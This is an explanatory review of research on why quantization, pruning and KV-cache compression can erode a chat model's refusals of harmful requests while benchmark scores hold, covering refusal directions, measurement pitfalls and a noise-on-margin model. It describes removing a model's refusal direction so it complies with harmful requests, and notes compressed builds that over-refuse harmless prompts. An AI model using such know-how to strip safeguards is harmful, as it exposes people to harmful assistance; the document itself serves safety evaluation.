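# Why compressing a language model can weaken its safety behaviour more than its general ability

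## What do quantization and pruning change, and what does safety training add?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 gigabytes in a 16-bit format.

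Compression is any change that makes a trained model smaller or cheaper to run. Two common kinds are quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and pruning, which replaces weights that seem unimportant with zeros. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) compared 13 compressed copies, or builds, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The 4-bit builds took up about 70% less space than the 16-bit original, and their average scores on five benchmarks were at most 1.5 points below the original's 69.5.

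Chat models usually go through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests. Some compressed models do about as well as the original on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, yet comply with harmful requests that the original refused. The explanation depends on how compression and safety training each change the model's weights.

### Rounding weights to a grid

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few allowed values. With b bits there are 2^b codes, so 4 bits give sixteen. The distance between two neighbouring allowed values is the quantization step. In the usual symmetric scheme, which Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, describes, it depends only on the number of bits and on the largest weight in the group:

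step = largest absolute value / (2^(b−1) − 1)

For a group of four weights, 0.31, −0.07, 0.02 and 1.05, the 4-bit quantization step is 1.05 / 7 = 0.15. Dividing each weight by 0.15 and rounding gives the integers 2, 0, 0 and 7. The file stores these integers and the step. Multiplying each integer by the step gives 0.30, 0, 0 and 1.05, so the second and third weights have become zero.

The rounding error is the quantized weight minus the original, here −0.01, +0.07, −0.02 and 0. It can never exceed half a step. The errors for a whole weight matrix form a matrix of the same shape, written E, and a model with quantized weights is the original with an E added in every layer. More bits shrink E quickly. At 8 bits the step for the same group would be 1.05 / 127, or about 0.008, and all four weights would barely change. As a rule of thumb, Kurt treats the error as random noise spread evenly over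 one step, in which case each extra bit cuts its variance by a factor of about four.

However, 4-bit methods can round the same weight differently. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides by 8 where the formula above divides by 7. The step is then 0.131, so −0.07 rounds to −0.13, nearly double its original size, instead of to 0.

### Sharing a scale

Many weights share one step, also called the scale, because storing a separate one for every weight would save no memory. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for an entire weight matrix. Per-channel quantization uses one for each output channel (a row of the matrix), and per-group quantization, as *OffQ* (2026) defines it, splits each channel into groups with their own scales. The standard formats in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, use blocks of 32 weights, and Lin and colleagues used groups of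 128 in their experiments.

Group size matters because the largest weight in a group sets the step for every weight in it. In the example, −0.07 became 0 because 1.05 was in the same group. If 1.05 were in another group, the remaining three weights would share a step of 0.31 / 7, about 0.044, and −0.07 would become −0.09. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) gives a similar 8-bit example, in which a tensor with a largest value of 2.341 has a step of 0.0184, but a part of it with a maximum of 0.892 gets a step of 0.0070 if it has its own scale.

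Jokar measures a group's exposure to outliers by its crest factor, the largest value divided by the root mean square of the group. In his running example, one outlier among 16 weights gives a crest factor of 3.7. The same outlier among 128 weights gives about 6.6, because the quantization step stays just as coarse while the typical value shrinks. Activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it processes a prompt, have far more extreme outliers than weights do, and these outliers may damage refusal in particular.

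### Pruning

Magnitude pruning removes the weights with the smallest absolute values by setting them to zero. At 50% sparsity, it removes half the weights. In the example group, these are −0.07 and 0.02, the same two that rounding set to zero. Pruning leaves the large weights unchanged.

| Original weight | Integer code at 4 bits | Quantized weight | Rounding error | After 50% magnitude pruning |
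|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.01 | 0.31 |
| −0.07 | 0 | 0 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1.05 | 7 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |

A small weight can still matter if it multiplies a large input. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, built their method, Wanda, on that observation. Wanda scores the weight that connects input j to output i as

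score(i, j) = |W(i, j)| × ‖X(j)‖

where ‖X(j)‖ is the norm of input j, its overall size across a sample of text. Suppose that the input to 0.02 is 100 times as large as the other three, which is roughly how far the biggest features in large models stand out. With the other norms set to 1, the scores are 0.31, 0.07, 2.00 and 1.05. Wanda now keeps 0.02 and zeroes 0.31 and −0.07. It ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its connections.

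Sun and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B averaged 59.7% on seven tasks before pruning. At 50% sparsity, it averaged 51.1% with magnitude pruning and 56.2% with Wanda.

### What calibration data does

The norm in Wanda's score is computed from calibration data, a small sample of text that a developer runs through the model before or during compression. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, note that the sample typically comes from general-purpose text collections. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. Plain rounding and magnitude pruning need no calibration data.

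AWQ and GPTQ, two widely used quantization methods, use the calibration text differently. AWQ uses it to measure the average size of the input to each channel. It then multiplies the weights that receive large inputs by some factor and divides those inputs by the same factor, which leaves their product unchanged. This reduces the effect of rounding error on those weights by about that factor, unless the enlarged weights become the largest in their group and increase its rounding step. AWQ also uses the text to choose the scaling strength, by comparing the layer's output before and after quantization.

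GPTQ looks for quantized weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output on the calibration inputs X, where W holds the original weights. It rounds the weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for each error. In the example group, rounding −0.07 up to 0 adds 0.07 times that weight's input to the output. If the next weight always receives the same input as the first, GPTQ can lower the next weight by 0.07 before rounding it, and the two changes cancel.

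The cancellation holds for text that resembles the calibration text. On other text, the two inputs may no longer vary together, and the adjustment then becomes an error. For this reason, Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can overfit its calibration set, while AWQ depends on it less because it takes only per-channel averages from the text.

### Quantizing the KV cache

A developer can quantize a model's KV cache without changing its weights. The cache stores the key and value vectors computed for each token so far, so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The attention mechanism uses these vectors to relate the next token to earlier ones. The cache grows with the length of each conversation and the number of conversations a server handles at once, and it can take up more memory than the weights.

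Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, round the cached key and value vectors and keep the weights at 16 bits. The arithmetic is the same as for weights, and so is the problem of shared scales. One scale may cover a whole layer, one token or one channel, which is a single dimension of the key or value vector. Weight quantization produces one error E that stays the same for every prompt, but the cache error changes with the prompt because the stored vectors do. A result about one kind of quantization therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

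### Post-training and refusal

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. The resulting model can continue a document but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Post-training then adjusts the same weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training rewards the language model for replies that score well. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected replies, without a second model.

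Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. It adjusts the same weights that produce the model's grammar and arithmetic rather than adding a separate filter, so anything that alters those weights can alter the refusals too. Safety training may also have changed the weights only slightly, in which case the rounding done in quantization could undo it.

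Researchers have found a surprisingly simple trace of refusal inside these models. Each token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers that successive layers update. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction in this space controls refusal in a range of chat models. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply their procedure as follows. They run 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model, record the activations at one layer and one token position, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

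r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Each combination of layer and token position after the instruction gives one candidate. Testing the candidates on another 32 prompts of each kind shows which works best.

Any two sets of prompts will differ somewhere in their average activations, so the difference r alone does not show that this direction is involved in refusal. Two interventions test whether it is. The removal test deletes the component along r from every activation, at all layers and token positions, replacing x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r rescaled to length one. If the model then complies with harmful requests, its refusals needed that direction. The addition test adds r to the activations while the model processes harmless requests. If the model then refuses them, the direction is enough to produce a refusal.

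Removing a model's refusal directions also greatly reduces how often its replies are judged safe. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate replies to 1,067 difficult prompts. They rated 90.6% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as safe, against 58.7% from a copy without its refusal directions. Some of the copy's safe replies probably weren't refusals, since a reply can be safe without being one.

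### The first few tokens

Whether a model refuses a request depends largely on the probabilities of the first few tokens in its reply. Xu and colleagues credit Qi and colleagues (2025) with the finding that safety training has its effect mainly on these early tokens. This is plausible because each new token depends on those before it. A set of instructions is unlikely to follow "I cannot help with", and a refusal is just as unlikely to follow "Sure, here are the steps".

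An evaluator can check how far refusal extends past the opening of a reply by prefilling it, which means writing the first words, usually an agreement to help, and letting the model continue. A model that still stops and refuses has learned to do so beyond the opening, while one that keeps complying has not learned this, or not well enough. Running the same prefilled replies on a compressed model and its original helps to separate damage to how the model begins a reply from damage to its ability to stop later.

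### Measuring safety and capability

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it complies with. The two should add up to 100%, but that depends on how researchers sort the replies. Chhabra and Khalili count an attack as successful when the reply contains no phrase from a list of stock refusals. Xu and colleagues use a classifier, a model trained to label replies. Kharinaev and colleagues use both human raters and a language model as judges, which agreed 92% of the time.

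The choice of scoring method matters most when compression badly damages a model. When Kharinaev and colleagues compressed the Llama model to 2 bits with a method called QUIP#, the share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose by 6.1 points, and replies that the raters marked as errors, meaning gibberish or endless repetition, rose by 5.6 points. A search for refusal phrases would have counted the gibberish as successful attacks.

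Researchers mostly measure capability by accuracy on benchmarks and by how well the model predicts ordinary text. The likelihood loss is the average, over all tokens in a text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.32 for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7.56 for one common 4-bit build and 8.96 for the most heavily compressed 3-bit build. The likelihood loss of the two compressed builds is therefore higher than the original's by about 0.03 and 0.20.

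Perplexity is a poor detector of lost refusals because it averages over every token. If compression halves the probability of one token in a text of 10,000, the average loss rises by ln 2 / 10,000, or about 0.00007, which is too little to notice. But if that token is the "I" in "I cannot help with that", the model may now comply. Xu and colleagues likewise describe refusal as a behavior rather than a likelihood. Perplexity is also an incomplete guide to capability. Three of Kurt's 5-bit builds have the same perplexity, 7.43, but their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, range from 75.7 to 79.1.

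Accuracy has its own pattern. Jiang and colleagues averaged ten tasks over six models and got 0.643 for the originals. Plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ gave between 0.627 and 0.638 at 4 bits, and all three collapsed to about 0.31 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, then, a fall in refusals from these methods may be just one symptom of a broken model. The 4-bit builds are harder to explain, and researchers have proposed six causes for refusals that weaken while other abilities hold up:

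- Many refusals are close calls, so a small error of any kind can tip them into compliance.
- Rounding error distorts the refusal direction or weakens the activations along it.
- A few outlier channels force a coarse step on every channel that shares their scale, and the signal that carries refusal sits among the channels that lose precision.
- Refusal depends on small weights, which pruning removes first.
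- Safety training changes the weights so little that rounding wipes out much of the change.
- Calibration uses harmless text, so compression methods preserve what such text needs and neglect what a model needs to recognize and refuse a harmful request.

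## Does compression really cost more safety than capability?

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that most of its AWQ and GPTQ builds refused far fewer harmful requests than the original models, without much loss in text quality. The other found that 4-bit AWQ builds were usually about as safe as the originals. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of models and partly from how the researchers measured safety and capability.

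### Builds that kept their quality and lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests when a compressed model still scores well on quality. Kadadekar ran the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts on 51 combinations of model and format. The six models, with 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights, appear in up to nine formats: the 16-bit original, six levels of GGUF (the llama.cpp file format) from 8 bits down to 2, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The baseline for the two largest models is the 8-bit GGUF build.

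Kadadekar calls a build "hidden-danger" if its refusal rate falls by at least 10 percentage points while its quality falls by no more than 2. The quality measure is BERTScore, which rates how close a model's text is in meaning to a reference answer. Nine of the 45 compressed builds met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The other two were among the 34 GGUF builds, one at 3 bits and one at 2 bits. No GGUF build with 4 or more bits met the definition.

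A language model, gemma3:12b, judged the replies. Kadadekar then had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of them. The two judges agreed on 89.9%, and all nine builds stayed in the hidden-danger class after the change of judge. However, two language models can make the same mistakes, and no person checked the labels. The study also has a single author and includes no model larger than about 7 billion weights.

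Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), an unsigned project report on the same 51 combinations, gives many of the underlying scores. The table shows some of these scores before and after compression, as percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge, ARC tests school science, and the refusal rates come from a keyword search.

| Build | MMLU | ARC | Refusal rate | Hidden-danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
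| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | 31.2 → 43.5 | 44.0 → 45.5 | 93.6 → 31.8 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 31.2 → 33.3 | 44.0 → 37.0 | 93.6 → 25.5 | yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 54.7 → 53.0 | 70.5 → 66.5 | 76.4 → 55.5 | yes |
| phi-2, GPTQ | 38.9 → 54.4 | 8.0 → 71.0 | 58.6 → 3.2 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPTQ | 54.4 → 46.7 | 37.0 → 70.0 | 84.1 → 36.4 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit GGUF | 54.7 → 54.7 | 70.5 → 70.5 | 76.4 → 66.4 | no |

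The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B fits the usual description of the problem: it lost a few points of accuracy, while its refusal rate fell by 21 points. The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-1.5B does not fit, because its BERTScore fell by 13 points and an ordinary quality test would have caught the damage.

Other rows are hard to believe. The ARC score of phi-2 rose from 8% to 71% after its weights were rounded, but rounding cannot have added scientific knowledge. Banterhearts attributes such gains to formatting, because the compressed model probably writes its answers in a form that the scoring program can read. Some of the gains in text quality also look misleading. Under GPTQ, the text from Llama-3.2-1B came closer to the reference answers, but it also became much more repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 0.996 to 0.848.

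The software may explain some of this. The GGUF builds, including the uncompressed baselines of the four smaller models, ran in Ollama, a program that uses llama.cpp. The AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's Transformers library. If the two programs present a prompt to the model differently, the model may format its answers differently and may also refuse less often, regardless of how compression changed its weights. Banterhearts does not try to separate the effect of the format from that of the software. Running the uncompressed models in Transformers would show how much of the loss comes from compression.

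Comparisons within the GGUF builds avoid this problem and show much smaller losses. In the four smaller models, the refusal rate measured by keyword search fell by 3.2 to 10.0 points in the standard 4-bit build. The largest loss was in Llama-3.2-3B, whose accuracy did not change, and that loss is at the edge of Kadadekar's definition. When the language model judged the replies instead, no 4-bit GGUF build's refusal rate changed by more than 2.7 points. The GGUF builds also had a small advantage because they use about 4.85 bits per weight, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds use about 4.

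The keyword search exaggerates the AWQ and GPTQ losses too. In the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, refusals fell by 44 points according to the judge, from 100% to 55.7%, and by 68 according to the keyword search. For phi-2, they fell by 28 points according to the judge and 55 according to the search. The losses are still large by the judge's count. But for the 8-bit Mistral-7B baseline, the search found refusals in only 23.6% of replies, while the judge found them in 91.3%. The GPTQ build of Mistral-7B is one of the nine hidden-danger cases, but a 12-point fall in a keyword count that misses most refusals is weak evidence.

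### Builds that lost nothing

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families. They compared the 16-bit original of each model with an 8-bit GPTQ build and a 4-bit AWQ build at six temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 replies from 161 configurations.

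In seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build had an attack success rate no higher than the original's. The clear loss was in SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety before compression. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Three of Kadadekar's five AWQ builds were hidden-danger cases, so either AWQ's effect varies by model or the software in Kadadekar's comparison accounts for much of the difference.

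Prasad and Pal found temperature to be a larger risk than quantization. At the highest temperature, their measure of decision instability reached 53.0% in the vulnerable models, even where average attack success hardly changed. A single reply sampled from the original model can therefore differ by chance from one sampled from the compressed copy. Together, temperature and quantization mostly did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

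Kharinaev and colleagues also got different results for different models. They applied four quantization methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a language model judged the replies to the same 1,067 difficult prompts that their linguists rated. The table gives the share of replies that the language model judged safe.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
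| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK, which protects a few important weight vectors from rounding, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. The number of bits is also a poor predictor of safety, since the 2-bit AQLM build of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QUIP# build.

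Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, are more pessimistic, concluding that quantization consistently degrades both fairness and safety. They tested safety in English, Korean and Arabic and found that it deteriorated most outside English, which an English-only test like Kadadekar's cannot detect. Their fairness results vary between models, as Kharinaev's safety results do. One test measures how well a model recognizes toxic comments, both overall and when the comments mention particular social groups, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. AWQ lowered Gemma-7B's score from 0.490 to 0.417, but Llama-3.1-8B's only from 0.741 to 0.734, and it left Qwen-2.5-7B's at 0.744. SmoothQuant, which also quantizes activations, raised Gemma's score to 0.548. Since Gemma's score was close to chance before quantization,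 neither change is good evidence that it became more or less fair.

### The choice of yardstick

Whether a loss of safety is disproportionate depends on what it is compared with. Xu and colleagues found that KV-cache quantization removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals while its perplexity rose by 3%. These percentages measure different things, so the fivefold gap between them is little evidence that safety suffered more than capability.

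A 3% rise in perplexity can mean that every correct token became 3% less likely, which would change almost none of the model's choices. It can also mean that one token in a hundred became 19 times less likely while the rest stayed the same. If those tokens begin the model's refusals, many refusals could disappear.

A refusal rate counts yes-or-no outcomes, so it can overstate a small change in the model or understate a large one. Suppose a model always picks its most likely token, and its first word will be either a refusing word or "Sure". If the probability of the refusing word falls from 51% to 49%, the model switches from refusing to complying. If it falls from 99% to 60%, the model still refuses, so the refusal rate stays the same.

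Benchmark accuracy, like attack success, counts yes-or-no outcomes, so it is a better comparison than perplexity. But it can hide changes, because answers that go from right to wrong can be offset by others that go from wrong to right. Relative changes can also mislead. In SmolLM3-3B, attack success nearly doubled, but the share of attacks that failed fell by only about a fifth, from 81.5% to 64.0%. Comparing "doubled" with a 1.5-point fall in benchmark accuracy mixes a relative change with an absolute one.

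The choice of safety test also matters. Kharinaev and colleagues tested their models on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about what is safe. The original Llama model averaged 73.9%, and so did the copy without refusal directions, which answers many harmful requests. A model can evidently recognize that something is dangerous and still help with it, so a study of lost refusals has to test how the model responds to harmful requests.

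Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, show that measurements of capability can be just as unreliable. They scored one 4-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B in different ways on the same 2,000 questions from HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. Quantization raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they compared the average probability per token of the two answers, but by only 0.8 points when they compared the total probability. When they listed the answers as A and B and asked for a letter, accuracy fell by 13.6 points. Quantization had changed which position the model preferred, and averaging over both orders of the answers reduced the drop to 7.3 points.

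### What a fair comparison looks like

A fair test measures safety and capability on the same build, gives the original and compressed models the same prompts, and counts flips, the prompts on which the two models decide differently, for both capability and refusal. Abbas and colleagues come closest to this. They tested eight small chat models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, at 16 bits and in a 4-bit format called NF4. The safety prompts were the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard collection. TruthfulQA, in the last column, tests whether a model prefers true answers over common misconceptions.

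| Model | Refusal flips | Change in refusal rate | HaluEval flips | Change in HaluEval accuracy | TruthfulQA flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 4.4% | −4.0 | 9.2% | −1.3 | 7.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.0% | −9.8 | 8.2% | +6.1 | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5.2% | +1.0 | 13.8% | −8.8 | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 17.7% | −6.2 | 7.8% | +0.6 | 8.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 2.7% | +1.2 | 5.3% | +3.0 | 2.9% |
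| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8% | −0.4 | 6.0% | −2.8 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8% | −0.8 | 8.6% | −5.4 | 5.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.1% | −18.5 | 14.0% | +9.7 | 5.5% |

Compression did not consistently disturb refusals more than other decisions. On average, 8.8% of the refusal decisions flipped, compared with 9.1% of the HaluEval answers. Three of the eight models, SmolLM2-360M, Gemma-3-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B, flipped more often on refusal than on either of the other two tests, and the other five flipped less often on refusal.

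After compression, the refusal rate fell significantly in four models and rose significantly in none. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the published rates imply that about 121 of the 520 prompts went from refusal to compliance and about 25 went the other way. HaluEval accuracy changed significantly in six models, rising in three and falling in three. One theory is that refusals tend to flip towards compliance because many of them are close calls.

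Two of the models with hardly any refusal flips may have had so few because the prompts were easy. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of the AdvBench instructions at 16 bits, so a moderate weakening of its refusals could go unnoticed. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, its refusal rate fell by 15.2 points at 4 bits, while Qwen2.5-0.5B's rose by 22.4 points. A compressed model that still refuses harmful requests at the same rate may have become more cautious about everything, and attack success rate does not measure that loss of capability.

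A fair comparison also needs a check on the replies themselves, such as the separate label for gibberish that Kharinaev's raters used. Abbas and colleagues compared their original keyword search, which looked for a list of phrases in the first 200 characters of each reply, with the judgments of two human annotators. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, the search found only a third of the refusals that the annotators identified. It missed some because one model family wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the list did not contain, and others because they began after a long preamble.

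With a corrected search, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits across the eight models. Using the human labels to adjust for the search's errors reduced the fall to 3.6 points, while harmful compliance rose by 2.6. The difference of roughly one point came from replies that neither refused nor helped. The adjusted figures assume that the automatic labels are as accurate for the compressed models as for the originals, and the annotated sample is too small to test this well. If the adjusted figures overestimate harmful replies at 4 bits by 2.6 points, there was no rise in harmful compliance.

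Some flips are not caused by the loss of precision in the weights. When Abbas and colleagues ran the prompts through SmolLM2-1.7B in a different order, the 16-bit model's label changed for one reply out of 520. With LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds activations, 35 labels changed, because a reply can depend on the other prompts processed with it. A count of flips between an original and its 8-bit copy would include these changes. In either order, the 8-bit copy's refusal rate was still 9 to 10 percentage points higher than the original's, so prompt order does not explain the increase.

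*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) provides a good baseline for how many flips to expect on ordinary text. For each original model, it fits a curve that relates the flip rate to KL divergence, a measure of how far the compressed model's predictions have moved from the original's. Across 802 compressed configurations, the average GPTQ or AWQ build came within 1% of the curve. If a build's refusals flipped much more often than its divergence on harmful prompts predicts, that would be strong evidence that refusal is unusually fragile in that build. If they flipped about as often as predicted, the build would simply have changed more on those prompts.

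### The claim that needs an explanation

The evidence does not support a rule that compression weakens safety more than capability. In some 4-bit builds, refusal rates fall by ten or more points while other scores barely change, but in many others they hold steady or rise slightly. The same method can be the safest for one model and the least safe for another. Xu and colleagues found similar variation in KV cache compression, where the precision at which refusals collapsed varied across a four-bit range between model families, in models with up to 72 billion weights. A good account has to explain why refusals decline in some builds but survive the same compression in others.

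## Are refusals close calls that a small error can tip?

The simplest explanation for lost refusals is that many of them were close calls in the original model. Compression slightly changes almost every score the model computes. A change too small to affect a confident decision can reverse a close one, so refusals could disappear even if compression changes their scores no more than any others.

### Noise on a margin

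A margin is how far a model is from switching its decision. For a refusal, it can be the gap between the model's scores, called logits, for a refusing first word and a complying one. The model turns logits into probabilities, and the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If a model gives "I", as in "I cannot help", a probability of 88% and "Sure" 12%, the margin is ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. At 51% and 49%, it is about 0.04.

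Suppose that compression adds noise to the margin, with an average of zero and a standard deviation (typical size) of s. The decision flips when the noise pushes against the margin and is larger than it. If the noise follows a bell curve, a decision with margin m flips with probability

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Only the margin in units of noise matters. A decision held by half a noise unit flips 30.9% of the time. At one unit the probability is 15.9%, at two it is 2.3%, and at three it is 0.13%.

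Xu and colleagues also treat refusal as a linear test on the activation vector h, in which the model refuses if w·h is above a threshold θ. An error ε in the activations then changes the margin, w·h − θ, by w·ε. Rounding errors in single coordinates don't follow a bell curve, but the sum of many small independent errors approximately does.

Removing one bit roughly doubles the noise, so the chance that a refusal flips can rise suddenly. A refusal with a margin of four noise units has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of flipping. With one bit fewer the chance is 2.3%, and with two bits fewer it is 15.9%. If most of a model's refusals have similar margins, many will fail within a bit or two of each other. This could help explain the sharp collapses that Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou found when they quantized the KV caches of eleven models (*The Channel Geometry of Refusal*).

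### How balanced errors can lower a refusal rate

Noise that averages zero favours neither refusal nor compliance, but it can still lower the refusal rate of a model that refuses most harmful requests, because that model has more refusals to lose than to gain. Suppose the original model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and compression flips 4% of the refusals and 4% of the compliant responses. The compressed model loses 38 refusals and gains 2, so its refusal rate falls from 95% to 91.4%. If the original model refuses only 500 of the prompts, 20 decisions flip each way and the rate stays the same. If the original refuses a share r of the prompts and a share f of each group flips, the refusal rate changes by f × (1 − 2r). These results are derived from assumed numbers, not measured.

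The same arithmetic can make refusal look more fragile than ability. If a model scores 70% on a test with two possible answers per question, and compression flips 4% of its correct answers and 4% of its wrong ones, the model loses 28 correct answers per thousand and gains 12. Its score falls by 1.6 points. The refusal rate fell by more than twice as much, although the model changed the same number of decisions on both tests.

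For jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round safety training, the derivation predicts little net change in the refusal rate. Models comply with many of these prompts, so noise should turn about as many compliant answers into refusals as refusals into compliant answers. If a model complies with more than half, noise should raise its refusal rate. Some test sets contain only jailbreaks that worked on the original model. Every flip on these sets is a new refusal, so a compressed copy can only look safer.

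The assumption that refusals and compliances flip equally often is doubtful. If a model refuses 95% of harmful prompts, its typical refusal is probably further from flipping than its typical compliance. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve with 95% of them above zero, and the noise is about a third as large as the spread of the margins. The model then loses about 20 refusals per thousand prompts and gains about 10, so its refusal rate falls by 1 point, rather than the 3.6 points that equal flip rates would give.

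Under this second assumption, balanced noise has trouble explaining the worst builds. To lower the refusal rate from 95% to 85%, the noise would have to be about 1.2 times the spread of the margins. The same relative noise on a two-choice test would cut a score of 70% to about 63%, which a developer would notice. Balanced noise can explain a ten-point loss of refusals with nearly unchanged accuracy only if the model's margins on the test are much larger, relative to the noise, than its margins on refusals.

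Balanced noise can at worst turn a refusal into a coin toss, so on average at least half of the refusals should survive. In Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate by keyword search fell from 93.6% to 31.8%, well below half. Keyword search exaggerates such losses. A judge found that the refusal rate in the GPTQ build of the same model fell from 100% to 55.7%. That is just above half, but if every refusal in the original had the same margin, balanced noise could explain the fall only if that margin were a seventh of the noise's standard deviation. A push towards compliance is a more likely explanation than such small margins.

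### Do flips gather among close decisions?

Reward models are a clean test of the formula because each of their decisions has an exact margin. A reward model scores each reply and picks the one with the higher score, so the margin is the difference between the two scores. Developers use these models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several replies. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) compressed eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, to 4 bits and tested them on the 2,985 pairs of replies in the RewardBench benchmark. They measured s directly, as the standard deviation of the change in margin. They also estimated s on half of the pairs and predicted the flips in the other half, to avoid fitting s to the flips it was meant to predict.

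The flips occurred mostly where the formula predicts. In each of 30 combinations of model and method, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips were decisions that the original model had made by a margin of less than two noise units. With NF4, 24.9% of decisions by the smallest model in one family had margins this small, compared with 7.0% for the largest. The smallest model also had a larger share of decisions flip, 6.8% compared with 1.2%. By this explanation, small models are more fragile because their margins are narrower relative to the noise.

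The formula was better at identifying which decisions were at risk than at predicting how many would flip. It predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations, usually by 20% to 45%. For language models acting as judges, which choose between two replies by writing A or B, it predicted too few in two of six cases. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did, including many that the original model had made by a margin of three to five noise units. A chat model deciding whether to refuse is more like these judges than like a reward model, so the formula may also underestimate refusal flips.

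The RewardBench results are also a check on the assumption of equal flip rates. The NF4 build of the Llama-3.2-1B reward model changed 119 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better, and its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%. With equal flip rates it would have lost about three points. But only about 2% of its correct decisions flipped, compared with 17% of its wrong ones, because the wrong decisions were closer calls. The GPTQ build of the same model lost 4.2 points, but with equal rates it would have lost about 7. Shewale and colleagues found more flips from right to wrong because there were more correct decisions to flip, not because quantization is biased towards wrong answers.

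Refusal follows the same pattern in at least one case. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, prefilled the replies of Qwen2.5-3B with compliant openings. An 8-bit version of the model changed the label of 9.6% of the replies but moved the share of harmful replies by only 0.7 points. If harmful and harmless replies had been equally likely to change label, that share would have moved by about 6 points.

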